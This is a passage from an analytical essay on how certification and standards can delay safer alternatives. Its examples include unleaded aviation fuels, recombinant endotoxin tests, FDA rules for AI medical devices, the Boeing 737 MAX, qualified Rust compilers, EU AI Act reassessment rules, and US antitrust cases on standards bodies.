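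| UL100, formerly UL100E | LyondellBasell and VP Racing | Fleet authorization expected 2027 | For test fuel only, late 2025 | Not yet approved |

VP Racing expected the FAA's tests of UL100E to finish by September 2026, according to AVweb's *PAFI UL100E Testing Targets 2026 Completion*. As of early November, there appears to have been no announcement that they had finished. In its July plan, the FAA expected fleet authorization in 2027.

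The FAA is also comparing all three fuels under the same conditions and expects to finish in spring 2027. It will then publish a revised plan, tentatively late that year. An airport manager with one spare tank therefore has good reason to wait. If she fills it with G100UL and most nearby airports later choose 100R, she may have to empty it and switch fuels.

Choosing the wrong fuel would matter less if the fuels could mix. Each company supports mixing its product with 100LL, but AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* reports that none supports mixing it with a competitor's unleaded fuel. GAMI had earlier said that G100UL could mix with Swift's fuels, but Swift advised against it. A pilot who leaves home with half a tank of G100UL could land at an airport that sells only 100R and be unable to top up, a problem she doesn't have with 100LL. The FAA expects the market to choose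 the fuel or fuels that replace 100LL, but acknowledges that incompatible products could divide the country into regional markets.

The spread of 100R may eventually show how much the lack of an ASTM standard held back G100UL. Swift obtained a production specification in September 2025, when the FAA had approved 100R only for certain Cessna 172s. The approval now covers more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 aircraft models. Swift Fuels (2026) said in July that airfields in 29 states would begin using 100R, many of them to replace UL94. In Europe it was on sale at eight airports by October, according to AVweb's *EASA Expands Swift 100R Approvals in Europe*, and one distributor there was charging slightly less for it than for 100LL. If 100R spreads across the United States over the next two years while G100UL stays at a handful of airports, the missing standard will look like a major reason,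 but if both fuels remain rare, price and uncertainty will look more important.

### Price and demand

The unleaded aviation fuel UL94 has FAA approval, an ASTM standard and a supplier, but as of early 2025 only 36 American airports sold it.

Centennial has had the most success with unleaded fuel. Between November 2023 and October 2024 it sold 159,536 gallons of unleaded UL94 and 582,903 of leaded 100LL, so UL94 made up 21 percent of its sales. But the airport paid for the owners' certificates and covered the whole price difference, which ranged from $1.13 to $1.88 a gallon. Naples, which also subsidised UL94, sold about 57,000 gallons of it a year and 350,000 of 100LL.

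The fuel seller at Montgomery-Gibbs airport in San Diego introduced UL94 in November 2024. Over two years, pilots there bought more than a million gallons of leaded fuel and just over 24 gallons of UL94, according to AVweb's *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*. Many aircraft can hold more than that in their tanks. AVweb's point that UL94 does not suit every aircraft can hardly explain such low sales. Even at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado, where the estimated share of eligible aircraft is unusually low, a fifth to a quarter of the piston fleet can use UL94.

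Price is the more likely reason. AVweb's *Avgas Prices Rise for Fourth Straight Month* reported that self-service UL94 averaged $7.87 a gallon nationally in October 2026, while 100LL averaged $6.82. These averages come from different sets of airports, so part of the gap may reflect where UL94 is sold. The National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) compared prices at the same airports in July 2024 and found an average gap of $0.68, even though some of the airports were subsidising UL94. Pilots pay the difference, but most of the benefit goes to people who live near the airport, and a technical standard cannot correct that mismatch.

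Price does not fully explain the slow adoption either. One flight school at Centennial had 24 aircraft with UL94 certificates and could buy the fuel from its landlord at the same price as 100LL, but it had not started using it. Some tenants at the airport were nervous because of what had happened at the University of North Dakota.

### What the critics of G100UL found

The university switched its large training fleet to UL94 in 2023 but went back to leaded fuel within months, after mechanics found wear on the exhaust valve seats, which lead had been protecting. Centennial has since heard from pilots whose engines overheated on unleaded fuel in hot weather.

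G100UL has had different problems. After sales began, some owners reported that it had softened or stained their paint and damaged the sealant in their fuel tanks. The aircraft maker Cirrus had already advised owners not to use it because of concerns about tank sealant. In a long trial by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, one engine of a twin-engine aircraft ran well on G100UL, but the wing on that side developed a fuel leak and stained paint. GAMI replied that the affected paint and seals were old or already in poor condition, and that 100LL can harm them too. In 2025 the FAA asked people who had used G100UL to report their experience, but it has not withdrawn the approval.

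Supporters of ASTM standards see these reports as the expected result of a company skipping the consensus process. Paint and sealant makers, tank builders and distributors know how their materials fail, and a committee lets them ask for tests before the fuel reaches customers. A supplemental type certificate relies more on what the applicant and the FAA think to check. This is a good argument, and it makes the fuel sellers' caution look reasonable.

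But the argument has limits, because UL94 had both FAA approval and an ASTM standard, and neither prevented the valve trouble in North Dakota. Some faults appear only when a large fleet flies every day. Cowan described the same difficulty with reactors.

G100UL is therefore an uncertain case under the four conditions for harmful lock-in. It is clearly better for people near airports because it contains no lead, but the trade is not yet satisfied that it is as safe for aircraft as the fuel it would replace. The delay also has several causes. The missing standard, the sellers' liability and the duty to stock 100LL are barriers that can produce lock-in, but the higher price of unleaded fuel would slow adoption even without them.

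### A test made from horseshoe crab blood

The second case, endotoxin testing, has fewer causes to separate. Many bacteria have outer walls containing endotoxins, which can remain after sterilisation has killed the bacteria. In the bloodstream, endotoxins can cause fever, shock and death, so drug makers have to test injected medicines and many medical devices for them. They once did this by injecting rabbits and watching for fever. Since the 1970s, most have used an extract of horseshoe crab blood cells, which clots on contact with endotoxin.

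Companies catch the crabs, drain some of their blood and return them to the sea. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, which manages the American crab fishery, assumes that about 15 percent die as a result. The companies were collecting roughly a million crabs a year by 2023, about twice as many as five years earlier. Shorebirds such as the red knot depend on the crabs' eggs during migration.

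The clotting is a chain reaction that begins when endotoxin activates a protein called factor C. In the 1990s Jeak Ling Ding and Bow Ho, at the National University of Singapore, copied the crab's gene for this protein into cells grown in a laboratory to make recombinant factor C. In the new test, endotoxin activates the factor C, which splits a synthetic compound and releases a fluorescent dye. The brighter the sample glows, the more endotoxin it contains. Because the test omits the rest of the chain, it avoids a common false alarm, in which the crab extract reacts to sugars from fungi or filters.

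The first commercial kit for the recombinant test appeared in 2003. For about a decade only one company sold the test, so a drug maker that adopted it would have had no other supplier if supplies failed. Patents, until they expired, discouraged competitors.

The larger obstacle was the test's status in the pharmacopeias, the official standards that drug makers and regulators use. Chapter 85 of the US Pharmacopeia, which covers endotoxin testing, specified the crab extract. In 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that firms could use recombinant factor C, but only as an alternative method. Firms that did had to validate the method and show that it performed as well as the official one. Firms that used the crab extract could rely on the pharmacopeia's method and only had to check that their product did not interfere with the test.

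The new test was legal for years but required extra work. Eli Lilly decided the work was worthwhile, and in 2018 the FDA approved its migraine drug Emgality, the first medicine whose final safety testing used recombinant factor C. A large, determined company could therefore overcome the barrier, but most companies had little reason to try, because the crab test worked and their patients would have noticed no difference.

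The European Pharmacopoeia gave recombinant factor C its own chapter from January 2021. The US Pharmacopeia took longer. It proposed adding the test to chapter 85 in 2019, then withdrew the proposal in 2020 and asked for more evidence. The delay reflected a scientific disagreement. Several comparisons had found the recombinant and crab-extract tests equivalent, but researchers at Charles River, a large seller of the crab extract, reported that recombinant tests sometimes detected less endotoxin in naturally contaminated samples. Both sides had commercial interests, since other firms were selling the recombinant kits.

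In 2024 the US Pharmacopeia's expert committee approved a separate chapter, chapter 86, for recombinant tests, and it became official in May 2025. A firm can now follow a published method instead of establishing its own, but it must still show that the test works with each of its products.

Changing the test for a drug already on the market also involves a mild version of the certified pipeline. The maker's licence names the test, so the maker has to notify the regulator before or after changing it, depending on how significant the change is. A company that sells the drug in dozens of countries may have to do this in each of them.

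Firms can switch more easily when a test is not specified in a product licence. Maloney, Phelan and Simmons argued in *PLOS Biology* in 2018 that purified water, which drug makers use in large quantities and test constantly, and other common materials account for about 90 percent of endotoxin testing. Firms could therefore replace most of their crab extract without changing the final tests on any drug. (Phelan helped found a conservation group that campaigns for the switch.) If they were right, licensing rules cannot fully explain why firms have kept the crab test. Habit, existing equipment and the small benefit to each firm of switching probably matter as well.

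It is too early to tell how much effect the 2025 chapter has had. Firms can adopt recombinant tests most easily for new drugs, which have no older licence to amend, but new drugs take years to reach the market. No regulator appears to publish a count of tests by method, and most claims of rapid uptake come from companies that sell the kits. The best indirect measure will be the number of crabs that companies collect in the years after 2025. A clear fall would suggest that the extra validation had been deterring firms from switching.

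Recombinant factor C offers a steadier supply and spares horseshoe crabs, but its advocates do not generally claim that it makes injections safer. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether firms would also leave a lifesaving improvement unused, though it does show how an official standard can favour an older method. The two alternatives faced different barriers at each step between approval and use.

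| Step | G100UL aviation fuel | Recombinant factor C |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | FAA approval for all spark-ignition piston airplanes in 2022; each owner needs a certificate | FDA acceptance by 2012, if the firm proved the method equivalent |
| Standard | No ASTM specification; GAMI uses its own | Own chapter in Europe from 2021 and in the US from May 2025 |
| Supply | Just over a million gallons made; airports must keep 100LL and so need a second tank or truck | One supplier for about a decade, several now |
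| Liability | Sellers fear lawsuits over a fuel without a consensus standard; engine makers withhold support | The drug maker answers for any toxin the test misses, and must report a change of method |
| Use | Four US airports in 2026 | Some new drugs and water testing; no public count |

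## How certification makes a safer change costly

Drug makers could use recombinant factor C long before the US Pharmacopeia included a chapter on it, but they had to do extra validation that users of the crab test did not. Many certificates create a similar imbalance. An assessor approves one version of a product or process. A firm that keeps that version usually pays nothing more, while a firm that wants to sell a different version needs another assessment, even if the new version is better.

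### When a firm will pay for reassessment

A firm that is considering a safer change can compare what it would gain with what the new assessment would cost. It gains only its own share of the safety benefit, because accidents also hurt people outside the firm. The change pays if:

share of benefit × yearly benefit × years of use > recertification cost + cost of delay

In a hypothetical example, a change to a product would prevent $8 million of accident losses a year. The firm would save a quarter of this through fewer claims and repairs, or $8 million over four years of use. Recertification would cost $5 million, and the six-month wait for approval would cost another $1 million a month, for a total of $11 million. The firm would lose $3 million by making the change, so it keeps the old version. Over the four years, the change would have prevented $32 million of losses, a net gain to society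 of $21 million after the costs of recertification and delay.

The firm would switch if it received more than about 34 percent of the benefit, if it expected to use the change for more than five and a half years, or if reassessment were free. Certification blocks the change here only because most of the benefit goes to other people, so making firms pay for more of the harm they cause could work as well as making certification cheaper.

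The firm may also be able to wait. Suppose it plans to release a new version in a year, which will need a full assessment anyway. If it includes the safer change then, it gets three years of benefit, worth $6 million to it, at little extra cost. But the change arrives a year late, and $8 million of avoidable accidents happen in the meantime. Where firms release new versions regularly, certification is therefore more likely to delay a safer change than to prevent it.

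The cost of recertification depends heavily on how much of the product the assessor has to examine again. A toy maker who changes a toy's paint can retest just the paint. Engineers can often check the components of conventional software separately too. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) explain in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that this doesn't work for most machine learning systems, which need intensive testing to assess their behaviour. A developer who retrains a model to remove one fault cannot show by inspection that everything else has stayed the same, so even a small improvement may require repeating most of the original tests.

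### Approval by similarity to an older product

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. If there is no suitable predicate, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA evaluates the device as a new type.

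*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The 159 that came through the 510(k) route had a median review time of 151 days, compared with 372 days for the nine that took the De Novo route. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since a new type of device raises questions that reviewers have not faced before. Nine devices are also too few for a precise comparison. Even so, the longer review gives makers a reason to choose a familiar design over an unfamiliar one. The first maker to take the De Novo route also helps its rivals, who can then use its device as the predicate for their own 510(k) applications.

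After a device is cleared, its maker needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) tells makers to count beneficial effects as well as harmful ones. A software change intended to significantly improve patients' results or reduce a known risk will probably need a new clearance for that reason alone. The maker is not allowed to sell the changed version until the FDA has cleared it.

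Many changes are exempt from this requirement. Makers can often record a software change in their own quality system without asking the FDA. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that under the draft guidance, updates made only to strengthen cybersecurity would typically not need a new 510(k) if they did not affect other parts of the device. Makers can also use a shorter procedure, the Special 510(k), for some changes to their own devices. Almarie and colleagues counted 20 Special 510(k)s among the 159 clearances. A maker whose change qualifies for one of these exceptions has a much weaker excuse for leaving a fault in place.

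Approval by similarity can also be too lenient. Each new device has to resemble its predicate, but small differences can add up along a chain of predicates. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced these chains for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third began with a device that contained no AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next. The paper describes this as a safety concern, but it reports only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components.

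The 2024 devices followed a similar pattern. They cited 141 different primary predicates. Almarie and colleagues classified 50 of these as not based on AI because they were missing from the FDA's public list of AI devices. If the list is incomplete, the true number is lower. So a maker can depart far from the original product through a series of modest changes, while a rival who proposes the same total change at once may face the longer review.

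Designers may keep a new product similar to one that is already certified, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. When Airbus announced the more efficient A320neo, Boeing could either design a new aircraft or fit larger engines to the 737, which had been flying since the 1960s. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper, and the FAA could certify the result as a variant of the existing aircraft, which spared airlines expensive simulator training for their pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required that training.

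The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. At first MCAS was meant to act only in rare situations when the nose was pitched steeply up. During development Boeing gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was judged acceptable. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

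The desire for similarity only partly explains the crashes. Boeing could have kept the old airframe and still used two sensors. Barkett and colleagues also blame competition and weak oversight, since Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the FAA's behalf. An entirely new aircraft might not have been safer, because new designs have faults of their own.

The 737's cockpit warnings are a clearer example of an older practice surviving. Newer airliners have a central system that displays warnings by priority to help pilots decide what to deal with first. The 737 lacked one, and the FAA excused the MAX from parts of its newer rules on crew alerts. After the crashes, Congress required modern alerts on any airliner certified after December 2022. Two versions of the MAX were still uncertified at the deadline, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements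 across the MAX fleet.

Supporters of the exemption argued that pilots who moved between MAX versions with different warning systems might make mistakes. The argument is reasonable, but it gets stronger with every aircraft that has the old system, so the similarity that made certification and training easier had also given the old warnings increasing returns to adoption.

### Tools that need approval too

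In some industries, assessors also look at the tools that engineers use to make a product. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, assigns each safety function one of four levels according to the risk if it fails. The car industry has adapted this approach in its own standard, ISO 26262, as Pouget and Zuhdi note. Both standards cover software, and engineers who follow them have to justify their confidence in tools that could introduce errors.

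A compiler, one of these tools, translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run. A faulty compiler can put an error into a correctly written program. For demanding safety functions, engineers therefore usually want a qualified compiler, which comes with evidence that it works reliably and a list of its known faults. The evidence applies to particular versions and ways of using the tool.

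Most safety-critical software is written in C or C++, and suppliers have sold qualified compilers for both languages for many years. Both allow a program to write outside the memory it has reserved, or to use memory it has already released. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70 percent of the serious security flaws in some of their major products to such errors. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them because its compiler rejects code that breaks its memory rules, unless the programmer has marked that code as unsafe.

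For years, a carmaker that preferred Rust had no qualified compiler for it. ISO 26262 lets a tool's record of successful use count as evidence for qualifying it, particularly for less critical functions, which favors tools engineers already use. A new compiler has no such record, a difficulty that new reactor designs also faced.

Ferrous Systems, a German company, removed much of this barrier in 2023, when the certification body TÜV SÜD qualified its Rust compiler, Ferrocene, for the most demanding level of ISO 26262. TÜV SÜD also qualified it for use under IEC 61508. Ferrocene is based on the ordinary Rust compiler. At launch it cost about €25 a month per user, so its price is unlikely to deter a carmaker.

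It is harder to say how much the qualified compiler has increased the use of Rust. Volvo Cars has used the language in a control computer of its EX90 electric car, but one example does not show what the industry is doing, and firms seldom disclose which compiler they used for a safety-critical product. It would help to compare functions that need a qualified compiler with those that do not. If Rust use grew faster after 2023 in functions that need one, the lack of a qualified compiler had probably been holding it back.

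Even with a qualified compiler, manufacturers face other obstacles to switching to Rust. They own large amounts of C code that assessors have already accepted, and code rewritten in Rust would have to be assessed again. They also need programmers who know Rust, and libraries (collections of ready-made code) that have suitable certification evidence of their own. Rust's developers release a new version every six weeks, far more often than a supplier can qualify one, so a team in the middle of a certified project will often keep its qualified version even after newer versions have fixed its known faults. Rust is easier to adopt in a new product than in an existing one, just as recombinant tests are easier to adopt for a new drug.

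### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies reassessment directly to AI. It classifies some systems as high-risk, including tools that rank job applicants and many AI medical devices. Before a provider can put a high-risk system on the market, it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

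Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for such a change. The definition has no general exception for improvements.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this definition has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device rules. A company that makes diagnostic software may have to assess the same update by different criteria under the two laws.

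The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment and education, now have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. AI embedded in products that already have their own EU safety rules has until August 2, 2028. One reason for the changes, according to the preamble of the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is that technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

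The transition rules may discourage change more than Article 43(4) does. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations until it significantly changes the design. It then has to meet all the high-risk requirements, including the conformity assessment.

Suppose a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants to private employers in November 2027. If it leaves the design alone, it can still sell the software in 2030 without having completed a conformity assessment. But if it discovers in 2029 that the software treats older applicants unfairly, and fixing the problem requires a significant redesign, it would lose this exemption and have to pay for its first certification as well as for the change. The Omnibus also allows providers to process sensitive personal data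 when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, so the same law makes such faults easier to find and, through the exemption, gives some firms a reason not to fix them.

This is a forecast from the legal text, since no provider has yet reached the dates. The cost of reassessment is also unknown. The Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems do the assessment themselves, which should be much cheaper than hiring an outsider. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, may need an assessment by a notified body, an officially designated organisation. The British Standards Institution (BSI) began a pilot service for these systems in October 2026, but Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that BSI could not yet issue formal certificates because it was still waiting for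 designation.

Article 43(4) also covers only high-risk systems, so it does not require a company such as Anthropic to repeat a conformity assessment when it changes how it trains a general-purpose model. The company could still face pressure from its customers. A firm that has built a high-risk product on one version of a model may prefer that version to stay available, because switching to a replacement could mean the product needs a new assessment.

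Voluntary certificates for AI differ in how much they would add to the cost of a change. BSI certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A developer could keep that certificate after adopting a safer training method, provided it managed the change properly. Another BSI scheme tests how well a finished application built on a language model performs, including the effects of the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards. Those results become less informative when the application changes. If buyers start to demand current results for each version, every update will become more expensive. Buyers who ask only for the management certificate will add little to the cost of updates.

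### Changes approved in advance

Regulators can reduce the cost of change by approving a plan for it before the maker knows exactly what the new version will look like. In the United States, such a plan is called a predetermined change control plan, and a 2022 law gave the FDA explicit authority to approve them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, explains what a plan should contain. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, their benefits and risks, and the methods and pass marks it will use to test them. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

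Suppose the firm in the invented example has such a plan. Checking the change against the plan costs $1 million and takes one month.

| | Full recertification | Change under an approved plan |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's share of the benefit over four years | $8 million | $8 million |
| Recertification or checking | $5 million | $1 million |
| Cost of delay | $6 million | $1 million |
| Firm's net result if it switches | –$3 million | +$6 million |
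| Society's net gain if it switches | $21 million | $30 million |

The firm now makes the change, even though it still receives only a quarter of the benefit.

At least one company has used such a plan to update its software without a new submission, though the update still had to pass demanding tests. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes this update to Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The update had to meet the original version's targets for sensitivity and specificity (how often the software correctly identifies people with and without the disease). The developers put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, so that the software was not tested on patients it had already seen. They also had to confirm that it performed no worse for particular groups of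 patients.

Almarie and colleagues found that only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent) had such plans, and suggested that makers were unsure how to use them. Timing may explain much of the low uptake, because the FDA didn't publish its final guidance until December 4, 2024, and the makers of most of these devices had only a draft to work from. Figures for 2026 would be a better test of whether makers adopt the plans.

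Cost may also limit the use of plans, because a maker has to write one before it knows which improvements will succeed. Suppose a plan costs $2 million to prepare, and the improvement it describes has a one in four chance of working. If it works, the improvement is worth $6 million to the firm, as in the table. The plan's expected value is then $1.5 million, which is less than it costs, so the firm would not write it. A large company that expects to make many updates can spread this cost more easily than a small one.

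The most important limit is that a plan can include only changes that somebody foresaw. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A maker could plan to retrain its software every year on data from more varied patients, but it could not easily plan for a training method that nobody has invented yet, which might be the improvement that matters most.

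A maker also takes a risk if it relies on its plan to make a change the plan may not cover. According to the FDA, a device that departs from its plan would generally be in violation of the law, and the agency could seize it or go to court. A cautious firm that is unsure whether a change fits the plan will file a new submission or leave the device as it is.

The AI Act has a similar exemption for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider specified it during the original assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the provider's description of the change must be. If authorities accept broad descriptions, the exemption could cover many safer changes, but it could also let a provider make large changes that nobody outside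 the company has examined.

Regulators could also make certificates expire at regular intervals. A developer would then have to pay for a new assessment even if it kept the old method, so switching at renewal would cost little extra. Between renewals, the developer would still have a reason not to switch.

### Changes that only seem safer

Engineers who propose a change as safer may be wrong. The FDA notes that a routine operating system upgrade can have unintended effects on other software in a medical device. The University of North Dakota's pilots and mechanics found worn valve seats only after switching to unleaded fuel. The expansion of MCAS had deadly results even though people had judged each step acceptable. A rule that let firms skip reassessment whenever they believed a change was safer would also give them a reason to describe every change that way.

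How strict a review should be depends on how much damage a mistake could do. Suppose seven in ten proposed changes would bring the $32 million benefit from the earlier example, three in ten would cause harm, and nobody can tell which is which without a review. With the $11 million review, no firm proposes a change, so society avoids the harm but loses the benefits. With no review, society gains on average unless each harmful change does more than about $75 million of damage, which one airliner crash could easily exceed. If the $2 million review catches the harmful changes, society gains an average of about $20 million per proposed change, which is better than having no review once a harmful change does more than about $7 million of damage.

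The cheaper review is better only if it catches the same mistakes, and even an expensive review may not check for the right ones. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports on a study of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices, which found only three whose makers had tested whether they improved patients' health. Most makers could show that their software measured or detected something accurately, but this is weaker evidence that patients do better. A regulator that rejects or delays an update on such evidence might be stopping a mistake or holding back a real improvement.

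Keeping the approved version also has risks. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, notes that makers generally lock their models after authorisation, although performance can deteriorate as conditions of use change. The FDA's database of adverse events does not capture gradual deterioration, because it does not count as a reportable event. A hospital that buys new scanners or starts treating a different group of patients may therefore be using software that is less accurate than it was when the FDA reviewed it. Reviewers who compare an update only with the original test results would miss this decline. They would need to test both versions on current patients to find out which is safer now.

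## Who writes AI standards and what they can exclude

Reviewers can judge a new version of an AI system only by tests that someone has already chosen. Engineers at established firms often choose them, because they know the current methods best and their employers can afford to send them to years of committee meetings. They tend to write their current practices into the standards. This is often sensible because those practices have a track record, but it can leave a newer and safer method legal yet expensive to defend.

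### The advantage of using the listed method

European Union law makes this advantage explicit. Under the EU AI Act's presumption of conformity, authorities treat anyone who follows a harmonised standard as meeting the law's requirement until someone shows otherwise. European standards bodies write these standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the presumption begins when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

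Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that uses its own method has to describe in detail how it meets the Act's requirements, and an authority can question every step. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can issue common specifications instead. A provider that departs from those must justify that its solution is at least equivalent. American drug makers that wanted to use recombinant factor C before 2025 had much the same burden.

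Providers of some biometric systems may assess their own systems if they have fully applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment. A company with a better way of testing face recognition might therefore have to pay for an outside assessment and wait for the result, while a rival that followed the standard could assess its own system.

The Act has a similar arrangement for general-purpose models such as Claude. Until there is a harmonised standard, developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025. A developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Under the code's safety chapter, alternatives with equal or better results deserve recognition. This helps a developer with a new method, though it still has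 to produce the evidence.

American law has weaker versions of the presumption. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, can protect a firm that discovers its own violation through an internal review. To qualify, the firm must also substantially comply with a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, or with another recognised framework.

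A standard leaves more room for new methods if it specifies an outcome rather than a method. Suppose one standard requires developers to train a model with human feedback, while another requires the model to refuse 99 percent of a set of requests for help with weapons. A developer could meet the second with any training method that works. But even this standard favours refusal over other approaches to safety. If a developer filtered information about weapons out of the training data, the model might answer the requests with harmless nonsense. It would fail a test that counts refusals, although it could not help anyone build a weapon.

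### Three attempts to exclude a rival

Firms can also deliberately use standards to exclude a competitor. An early example is the US Supreme Court case *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co* (1961). Radiant made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas suppliers and rival burner makers, tested burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice but did not get the seal. It claimed that competitors influenced the tests and that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones. It also claimed that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal, so customers had no reason to buy them.

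The company also accused the defendants of spreading false reports about unapproved equipment and urging towns to make the seal compulsory, according to the Seventh Circuit's earlier ruling in *Radiant Burners Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company*. The Seventh Circuit rejected the lawsuit because Radiant had not alleged harm to the public at large. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that antitrust law forbids a joint refusal of this kind even if it destroys only one small manufacturer. The Court decided only that the lawsuit could go ahead, not whether the accusations were true or the burner was safer.

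*American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), a US Supreme Court case, concerned a company that misused the interpretation of a standard against a rival. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. Because a boiler with too little water can explode, the code required heating boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest level visible in the gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel sold a competing device with a short time delay, so it did not cut off the fuel every time the bubbling water dipped for a moment.

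In 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME forwarded the letter to Hardin, who wrote in reply that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. He treated the reply as unofficial, which let him avoid showing it to the full subcommittee, but ASME still sent it out on its stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code.

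The answer was wrong, because a device with a delay could comply if the installer placed it high enough for the fuel to stop in time. ASME's committee conceded in 1972 that the code did not prohibit delays, but customers stayed wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold nearly everything it owned for salvage value. The US Supreme Court held ASME liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even if they had acted only for their own or their employers' benefit. The Court thought ASME was best placed to prevent such abuses.

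The boiler code was mainly an outcome standard. It required the fuel to stop before the water fell too low. Hardin's letter turned this requirement into a ban on one design. An outcome standard therefore protects new methods only if the people who interpret it have no stake in the old ones.

The third case, the US Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), was about a vote on the National Electrical Code. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the code, and many state and local governments adopt it into law almost unchanged. Insurers, inspectors and testing laboratories also rely on it. In 1980 the code permitted steel conduit, the tubing that carries electric wires through walls. Indian Head had begun to sell plastic conduit and proposed adding it to the code. The company claimed that plastic was cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits,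 but there were also scientific grounds for concern that it might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against the proposal. They spent over $100,000 on membership and attendance, and group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits when and how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members voted for plastic conduit by 390 to 164.

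A jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. The jury still found that Allied had subverted the process, and it awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that because governments routinely adopted the code, influencing it was a form of lobbying, which antitrust law protects. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument because no government had given the association official authority and some of its decision-makers had a financial interest in limiting competition. Companies could still present evidence against a rival's product, as long as they did not pack the meeting with voters who shared their interest.

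The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of less than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. The packed vote probably delayed the use of plastic conduit in low buildings by about three years. The delay it caused for tall buildings is harder to estimate, since the fire risk might have delayed approval anyway.

### What antitrust law leaves uncovered

An AI company that lost business because a private standards body rejected its method could bring a similar case, but it would probably wait years for the result. Hydrolevel won in the Supreme Court 11 years after Hardin's letter, and Indian Head won eight years after the vote. A method for training AI could be out of date long before then.

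An antitrust suit also depends on somebody having lost money. Indian Head could sue over lost profits because it sold conduit. A university researcher who publishes a safer training method for anyone to use has no profits to lose, so a standards body could ignore the method without much fear of a lawsuit.

A private standard that seems harmless because it is voluntary can become much harder to challenge once a government writes it into law. The jury awarded Indian Head nothing for the effect of governments adopting the 1981 code, and companies that persuade a government to restrict their rivals are generally immune from antitrust liability.

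### Europe's late standards

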